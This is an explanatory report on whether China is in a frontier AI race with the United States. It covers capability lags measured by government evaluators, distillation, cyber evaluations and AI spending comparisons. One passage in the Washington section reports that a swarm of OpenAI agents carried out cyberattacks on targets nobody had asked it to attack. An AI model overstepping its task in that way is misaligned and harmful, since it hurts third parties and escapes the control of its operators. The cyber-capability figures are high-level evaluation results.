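# Whether China is in the frontier AI race, and what its regulation of technology suggests about its appetite for risky AI

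## What would it mean for China to be in the frontier AI race?

The world's most capable AI systems come from companies in the United States and China, and many American officials and executives describe the two countries as rivals in a race. They usually say China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, before the United States does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, calls China second only to the United States in AI capabilities and the country most likely to overtake it. Critics answer that the race is mostly between American companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considered Anthropic and OpenAI dominant and thought China was too far behind to threaten the American lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum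 and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question China's intent more than its ability, and think it does not yet appear determined to race.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, so a model at the frontier can fall well behind it within months. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is a much less ambitious goal. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of frontier models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone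 can download, run and modify.

### Capability, intensity and intent

"China is in the race" can mean that Chinese companies have models near the frontier (capability), that China commits money, compute and staff on a scale comparable with the leading American laboratories (intensity), or that China aims to reach AGI or superintelligence first (intent).

A company can have capability, intent or intensity without the other two. A hypothetical company that waits for each new American model, trains its own model on the outputs (known as distillation) and catches up within months has capability, but its budget may be modest and it may have no wish to be first. A company whose founder vows to beat everyone to AGI, but which has only a thousand chips and mediocre models, has only intent. A company with vast data centres and a large research staff, but poor results and no goal beyond selling software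 to factories, has only intensity.

In practice, China shows a fair degree of capability without matching intensity. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, although the top American laboratories have roughly sixteen times the compute. An earlier ChinaTalk piece, from April 2025, presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic's strongest evidence was a funding round in which China's industry ministry listed "AGI" as a focus area, but the projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips each, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

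*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its actions on frontier AI are driven primarily by the goal of reaching AGI faster than others. A fast follower, which lets competitors do the exploring and then copies what works, can stay close to the front without racing in this sense. The journalist Garrison Lovely, posting online as garrison, drew a similar distinction between China racing as a country and Chinese companies fast-following American ones that openly want AGI.

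People also disagree about what winning the race would mean. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory, which is more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. China could compete fiercely for customers, or for the use of AI in factories, without planning to be first to AGI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) therefore asked Amodei: a lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?

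### Who "China" is

Phrases like "China wants" or "China is building" lump together people with different jobs and ambitions. Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Communist Party's small body of senior leaders, are at the top. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo used the Chinese term for AGI for the first time, and readers abroad have since argued about which of its meanings the leaders intended. The State Council, China's cabinet, led by Premier Li Qiang, turns the leadership's priorities into national plans.

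The ministries below them have different priorities. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, treats AI as a source of growth and has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology funds industrial projects, including the 1,024-chip ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and main author of China's AI rules, can hold products back. The search company Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to offer it to the general public. The local governments of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have also announced AGI initiatives that pool compute and data, though according to ChinaTalk's sceptic the details focus on healthcare, public services and self-driving cars.

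The large firms include Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Alibaba began in online commerce and now sells cloud computing, builds its own models and invests in smaller AI companies. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also builds models and invests in start-ups. Huawei matters mainly because it designs AI chips, which China needs because it has trouble buying American ones.

Among China's AI executives, the start-up founders sound most like their counterparts in Silicon Valley. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and funds it through his investment firm High-Flyer, says its goal is AGI. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), has spoken of research on superintelligence. By contrast, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that the best current AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how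 to get there.

A quotation from Liang is therefore good evidence about DeepSeek but weak evidence about the Politburo. Liang met both Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, but Chinese leaders meet many company founders, and ChinaTalk's sceptic noted that hardware makers had the best seats. The April 2025 debate ended with a verdict for the sceptic, especially on government policy, and a complaint about the question, which wrongly assumes a single actor. That verdict is now well over a year old, which is a long time in AI.

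### Why the answer matters in Washington

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves AI. He argued that AI systems were doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), and that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked it to attack. American politicians responded within days by pointing to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that a moratorium would mean losing "our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). President Donald Trump declared that whoever wins AI, wins. Amodei had himself conceded part of the point, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead.

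*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that explains why a lead of some months could matter so much. It holds that once AI can do most AI research, the leader will improve faster than everyone else and the gap will keep widening. On this view, the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and other military technology, until it can easily disarm its rivals and stop their AI programmes. Someone who believes this would see a Chinese plan to be first as an emergency, while someone who thinks of AI as more like electricity would see coming second by half a year as a commercial nuisance.

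Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a game between two countries. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does, because 4 beats 3 if the rival holds back and 2 beats 0 if it races. The two philosophers reject these scores. They argue that a race adds to the danger of nuclear instability and of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and that the winner runs those risks too. Even with these dangers counted, racing may still be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible, and they point out that each side's conduct affects the other's. So a good part of the American argument for racing depends on what China is doing and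 what it would do if the United States eased off.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, calls the standard objection to slowing or regulating American AI the "but China" bundle. People who make this objection cite both inputs (talent, electricity, data) and uses (sales, the popularity of open-weight models, the spread of AI through the economy) as proof that China is catching up at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity does not make up for missing chips. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough to permit a slowdown, nobody had a clear answer. This is a real weakness in the objection, because without a stated threshold, no lead would count as large enough.

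The size of the proposed restraint matters too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would cost American companies perhaps 1–2%, compared with a roughly tenfold advantage in compute. This is a decent answer to people who cite competition with China as a reason to oppose testing requirements. It does not apply to a moratorium in America alone, which Johnson was rejecting, though most people who want a pause want China to join it.

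### Who has told the race story, and for what

American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies and officials then used it. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, found the same argument being used against antitrust and privacy rules.

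Security officials also appealed to the idea of an AI race. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

The boldest proposal came on 19 November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. It described the two countries as "neck and neck", as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes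 for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* noted, but that phrase covered a range of emerging technologies, and the leader varied from one to the next. Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence thin, and argued elsewhere that the commission's failure to find proof of a Chinese race to AGI was telling. A secret programme might leave little trace in a public report, but the failure is still some evidence against such a race, because a commission that wanted to persuade Congress had every reason to publish what it could.

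Also in 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, warned on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". By 2025, both sides of the dispute over chip controls were using the story of a race. Amodei invoked China to argue for tighter controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

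Transformer documents plenty of commercial interest, which explains why executives repeat the race narrative but doesn't show that it is false. Washington's belief in a race may also help cause one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold.

Most of these appeals to China assume that Beijing would keep developing frontier AI if Washington held back. Some people dispute this by pointing to the crackdown. Between November 2020 and 2022, the Chinese state imposed fines, bans and new rules on its internet, gaming and tutoring companies, and ended most for-profit tutoring in school subjects, because it judged that they were harming society. They argue that a government willing to do that to profitable industries would also restrain its AI companies if it came to see their work as dangerous.

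## How far behind the best American models are the best Chinese ones?

Most evaluators who measured the gap in 2026 found that the best Chinese models performed about as well as American models four to eight months older. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. But during 2026 the press reported that the gap had shrunk to 6% and then to 3%, and a fellow at a Washington think-tank wrote that China had caught up.

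### Measuring the lag in months

Evaluators measure a capability lag by giving Chinese and American models the same tests, finding the American model that did about as well as a given Chinese one, and counting the months between their releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, adapted its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions or tasks.

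In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then. On a scale where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 was roughly level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

In its technical report, DeepSeek rated V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were only two months old, but DeepSeek had chosen the tests. CAISI's tests included two whose questions are not public. On ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three public sets of competition mathematics.

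The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautioned that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. The worry is fair, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found much the same thing. He put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

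Tveit Ihle's finding may also explain why Epoch's figure for the same months is so much lower than CAISI's. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the lag averaged four months between January and May. They compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with America, because some American companies also publish their weights.

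The lag was shorter for the next strong Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use.

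### Cyber skills

Governments watch cyber skills especially closely, because users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It found that on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched American models that were four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It warned against applying these results to other abilities.

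GLM-5.3 followed in August. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI estimated that it was around four months behind on cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the same model six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presented this as a gap in general intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the index covers only cyber skills.

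The difference of two or three months between the estimates matters because cyber ability jumped in that time. Counting back from August, CAISI's estimate leads to April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Barry's leads to January or February, before the jumps. So the two evaluators seem to disagree about whether a Chinese company has reproduced them. Anthropic's own tests support CAISI's answer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks without human help. It produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. GLM-5.3 did less well in tests by Irregular, a security research firm. It completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of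 ten in a similar but not identical test.

### The reports of near parity

The lowest percentage estimates of the gap come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. The AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed". It reported that the best American model led by 2.7% in March, and that American and Chinese models had swapped the top position several times since early 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

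The 3% gap reported in October also comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) attributed the estimate to the same analyst, Robert Lea, and the smaller gap to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. The 6% and 3% figures come from the same series, so they don't independently confirm each other. Neither report names the index behind the series, although ChinaTechNews mentions two Chinese entries in the global ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark for language models. Estimates also differ between sources, with Stanford's March figure less than a third of Bloomberg Intelligence's May figure.

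Much of the excitement was about Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines the results in an Intelligence Index, ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took it as proof that China can close the gap quickly. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted, wrote that it had toppled the conventional wisdom of a lag of six to eight months. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

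Government tests found Kimi K3 weaker than the best American models at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In AISI's 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

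Chinese experts are divided too. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months. His earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates, in which the lag since 2023 has never exceeded 14 months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy for information technology, considered Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools. His assessment fits the private tests fairly well.

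### Why a small percentage can go with a long lag

Easy tests make strong models look alike. CAISI's 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If V4 solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time, a gap of less than three points, even though the difference in ability is the same. An average over mostly easy tests will therefore show near parity, and if nobody replaces the tests as models improve, the gap in scores will shrink even when the lag does not.

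The gap also depends on the kind of task. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 scored 81 against 85 for Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks in a computer's command line, but only 13 against 26 on long programming projects. That is a gap of about 5% on the first kind of task and 50% on the second. But this pattern doesn't always hold. For example, KrASIA noted that GLM-5.3 ranked second only to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects.

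Percentages can also exaggerate how far behind Chinese models are. In June, Fable 5 was about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' tests, but a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had appeared only four months earlier. When an American company releases a much stronger model, the percentage gap jumps that day, but the lag in time stays the same because the Chinese model still matches the same older American one.

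Rankings also depend on the date. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Axios had pointed out in July that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 were on the way. Observers tend to declare parity just after a Chinese release, when the gap looks smallest.

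By late November the ranking looked worse still for China. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, adding tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. In August, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gave that model 60 points under the previous version of the index. If 47 is now the best Chinese score, GLM-5.3's score has fallen by at least 13 points even though the model itself has not got worse. The 18-point gap in November is real on the new tests, but it can't be compared with older gaps to show a trend.

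Finally, evaluators can test only the models that companies make available to them. CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 compares publicly released models, so it excludes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected cyber defenders. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* attributes to Epoch the same caveat, that closed laboratories keep their most advanced models out of public comparisons, so the true lag is probably longer than the measured one. Chinese companies also hold models back, though perhaps for less time; Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests.

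### What a few months are worth

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lag of L months shortens the tasks a model can handle by a factor of 2^(L/3.6). If the best American model could do a task that takes a person 24 hours, a Chinese model could do a task of about 11 hours if it were four months behind, six hours if seven months behind, and just over four hours if nine months behind.

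The calculation assumes that both countries' models improve at the same steady rate, and that a lag found on other benchmarks also holds for METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. The second assumption is doubtful, because GLM-5.2 did much worse on long programming projects than on short command-line tasks, and AISI found a longer lag in its network attacks than on its short tasks. The true factor may therefore be larger for long tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made the comparison directly for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of the tasks models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail by 5.7 months, so they handle tasks half as long.

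Under these assumptions, a constant seven-month lag means a larger gap in what the models can do when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every seven months, the leading model could handle tasks twice as long as the model behind it could. With doubling every 3.6 months, it can handle tasks nearly four times as long.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Investors panicked. Nvidia temporarily lost 17% of its value, and the Nasdaq fell 3.1% in a day. R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out eleven days later, scored 141.

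For the rest of that year the American companies pulled ahead. Alibaba's best Qwen3 model scored 145 in July, as did Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April, its GPT-5 scored 150 in August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November. Epoch's margins of error are around three points, so small differences mean little. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones.

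Chinese developers released V4 in April 2026, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 in August and V4.1 Flash in September. Evaluators have measured the following lags for these models.

| Chinese model | Evaluator and tests | Closest American match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, general | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, general | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
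| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI, cyber, in The Straits Times | not given | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, cyber | not given | 6–7 months |

On this evidence, the lag shrank between spring and late summer 2026. Even in spring, people disagreed about whether it was growing. CAISI's chart showed the American models' lead growing, while Artificial Analysis' index showed a fairly constant gap.

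In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The lag of the best Chinese models has probably grown again since then. American companies have released several much stronger models, while Alibaba's Qwen 4 seems to have disappointed its users. Reuters reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Zhipu had delayed its planned releases because it didn't have enough chips. No evaluator seems to have published a lag for the newest Chinese models. Tom's Hardware mentions nine months, but as an estimate of what the gap could become if American companies keep others from copying their models.

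The lag looks roughly steady over the whole period, at around half a year or a little more. It narrows when a Chinese company has a good release and widens when American companies respond. Elon Musk predicted in June that China would match that month's frontier by early 2027. That is about what a steady lag of seven months implies, though many readers took it as a bold forecast. Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it would not take that long.

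### Distillation

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models. To do this, a developer sends a model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers, along with the reasoning behind them where it is visible. The new model picks up skills that took the original developer a lot of computing power and failed experiments to produce. The objection is to distilling a competitor's model without permission, not to companies distilling their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

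On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models. The Korea Times reported that the agencies called the activity aggressive, malicious and targeted. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of running a coordinated operation against its models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to sanction any company that stole intellectual property. Moonshot had not responded publicly as of late July, according to Exame.

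Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress. They have some support abroad. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work, and points out that the first GLM model dates from March 2021, well before ChatGPT. Skill and copying could both have contributed, since a team has to be quite capable to turn millions of answers copied from other models into a good model. The public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

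Test results give ambiguous evidence of distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker on cyber exploits than its general ranking implied. This is plausible, since American companies put safeguards on their public models that block many requests for exploits, so a copier would collect few good examples. But only a month later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploits. Z.ai could hardly have copied that skill from Mythos, which few outsiders could use. It might have learned something from GPT-5.5, which was public, or developed the skill itself.

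The origin of a capability doesn't affect the risk of misuse, because a downloaded model that can break into a network is equally dangerous whether its developer copied that ability or developed it independently. But the origin does matter for the race. If two developers work independently, a six-month lag means the second is half a year from the same discoveries. If the second relies on the first one's outputs, the lag mostly measures how quickly it can copy, and is little evidence of whether it could ever take the lead. Such a follower would also slow down if the leader did, once it had caught up. This weakens the argument that an American slowdown would let China take the lead, but only to the extent that Chinese companies depend on copying.

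American companies are now making it harder to copy their models through distillation, which should show how much Chinese developers depend on it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the change. If Chinese models fall well behind during 2027, reduced distillation will look like a large part of the reason, but its effect will be hard to separate from that of the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, which the US government tightened the same autumn.

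## How much money, computing power and staff do the two sides commit?

American companies will spend about four to eight times as much on AI as Chinese companies in 2026, depending on what the estimate counts. Since 2022 the United States has acquired about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and its leading laboratories pay their researchers far more. But Chinese spending has roughly doubled this year, and American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so their lower spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition.

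### Capital spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, plan up to $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, an average of $181 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, about $11 billion. Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan, about $18 billion, in the financial year that ended in March 2026, about a third of the 380 billion yuan it pledged in early 2025 to invest over three years.

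ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has bigger plans. It spent about $25 billion in 2025, and in May The Straits Times reported that it was discussing as much as $70 billion for 2026 (the headline's $89 billion is in Singapore dollars). The newspaper's sources called that figure preliminary. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* gave a much lower figure the same month and attributed part of the increase to the rising price of memory chips.

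The listed companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 126 billion yuan in the second quarter, 105% more than a year earlier, according to the investment bank Jefferies, cited in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). This was 25% of their revenue, compared with 33% for American cloud companies. In late 2025, Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* had reported shares of 10% and 27%. But one quarter is limited evidence. Over the four quarters to June, Chinese capital spending grew by only 30%, and American spending by 76%.

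Forecasts for the whole of 2026 differ mainly in what they count. The consulting firm Rhodium Group expects China to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). 世界新聞網's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國* gives Rhodium's figure for the United States. *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (Caixin Global, 2026) summarises a similar forecast from the rating agency Moody's, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) quotes one from Goldman Sachs. The highest figure for China comes from a research team at the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think-tank, and is reported in *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (The Korea Times, 2026).

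| Forecast for 2026 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, largest technology companies (Heffernan) | $764bn | $102bn | 7.5 |
| Rhodium, AI infrastructure (世界新聞網) | about $800bn | $139bn | 5.8 |
| Moody's, largest technology companies (Caixin Global) | over $785bn | $140–165bn | about 5–6 |
| China Finance 40 Forum, all AI spending (The Korea Times) | $840bn | $220bn | 3.8 |

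The Chinese team reached $220 billion by adding $60 billion for training and running models to $160 billion of capital spending. Some of that $60 billion presumably pays for using data centres already included in the $160 billion, so the total may count some money twice. When the team compared only the capital spending of large technology companies, it found that China spent an eighth as much as the United States.

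China is catching up in relative terms, but from a much smaller base. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies in 2025. Moody's expects the gap in computing infrastructure to keep widening, because American spending is growing by a smaller percentage but by more dollars.

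### AI spending as a share of GDP

The United States has the larger economy, so a fairer measure of effort is spending as a share of GDP. In round figures, American GDP is about $32 trillion and Chinese GDP about $20 trillion. With Rhodium's forecasts, the shares are:

- United States: $800 billion ÷ $32,000 billion = 2.5%
- China: $139 billion ÷ $20,000 billion = 0.7%

As a share of its economy, the United States commits about 3.6 times as much to AI as China does, compared with 5.8 times as much in dollars. The estimate most favourable to China, based on the China Finance 40 Forum's totals, is 2.6% for the United States and 1.1% for China, a ratio of 2.4.

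This estimate of China's share may be too low. Stan describes the 932 billion yuan as the spending of 13 listed companies, and neither ByteDance nor Huawei is listed. If the sum leaves out ByteDance, and ByteDance really spends $70 billion, China's share rises to about 1%. But 世界新聞網 presents the same sum as a national total, in which case no other company's spending needs to be added.

The ratio also ignores prices. Data centres cost much less to build in China, so a given sum buys more buildings and cooling. Chips are the largest exception. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, if the Huawei chip costs $20,000. (The two are level on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, which matters more for some kinds of work.)

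Not all capital spending goes to frontier AI, and a country could spend 2.5% of its GDP on data centres without training any frontier models. Tencent and Alibaba can earn back the cost of their chips through better-targeted advertising and product recommendations, and American cloud companies rent much of their capacity to ordinary businesses.

### Investors and revenue

Stanford's AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion it counted in Chinese ones. Stanford warns that the comparison misses much of the money from Chinese government guidance funds, through which the state acts as a venture capitalist. These funds have become more important as foreign investors have withdrawn. Foreign venture capital played a major role in Chinese technology before 2018, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial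 Policy*.

Chinese state funds could narrow the gap considerably but not close it. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, puts China's new national guidance fund at $138 billion. If its managers spent all of that on AI companies within five years, a very generous assumption, Chinese state and private investment together would come to about $40 billion a year. American private investment would still be seven times as large.

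Chinese start-ups have found it much easier to raise money in 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax, both model developers, listed in Hong Kong in January, according to Global Neighbours' *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*. Together with Moonshot and DeepSeek, they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from January to August, compared with about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. DeepSeek still had no outside investors in early 2025. Semafor reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, and that Zhipu would spend the proceeds of a second listing, in mainland China, on pursuing AGI.

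The American laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups combined, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

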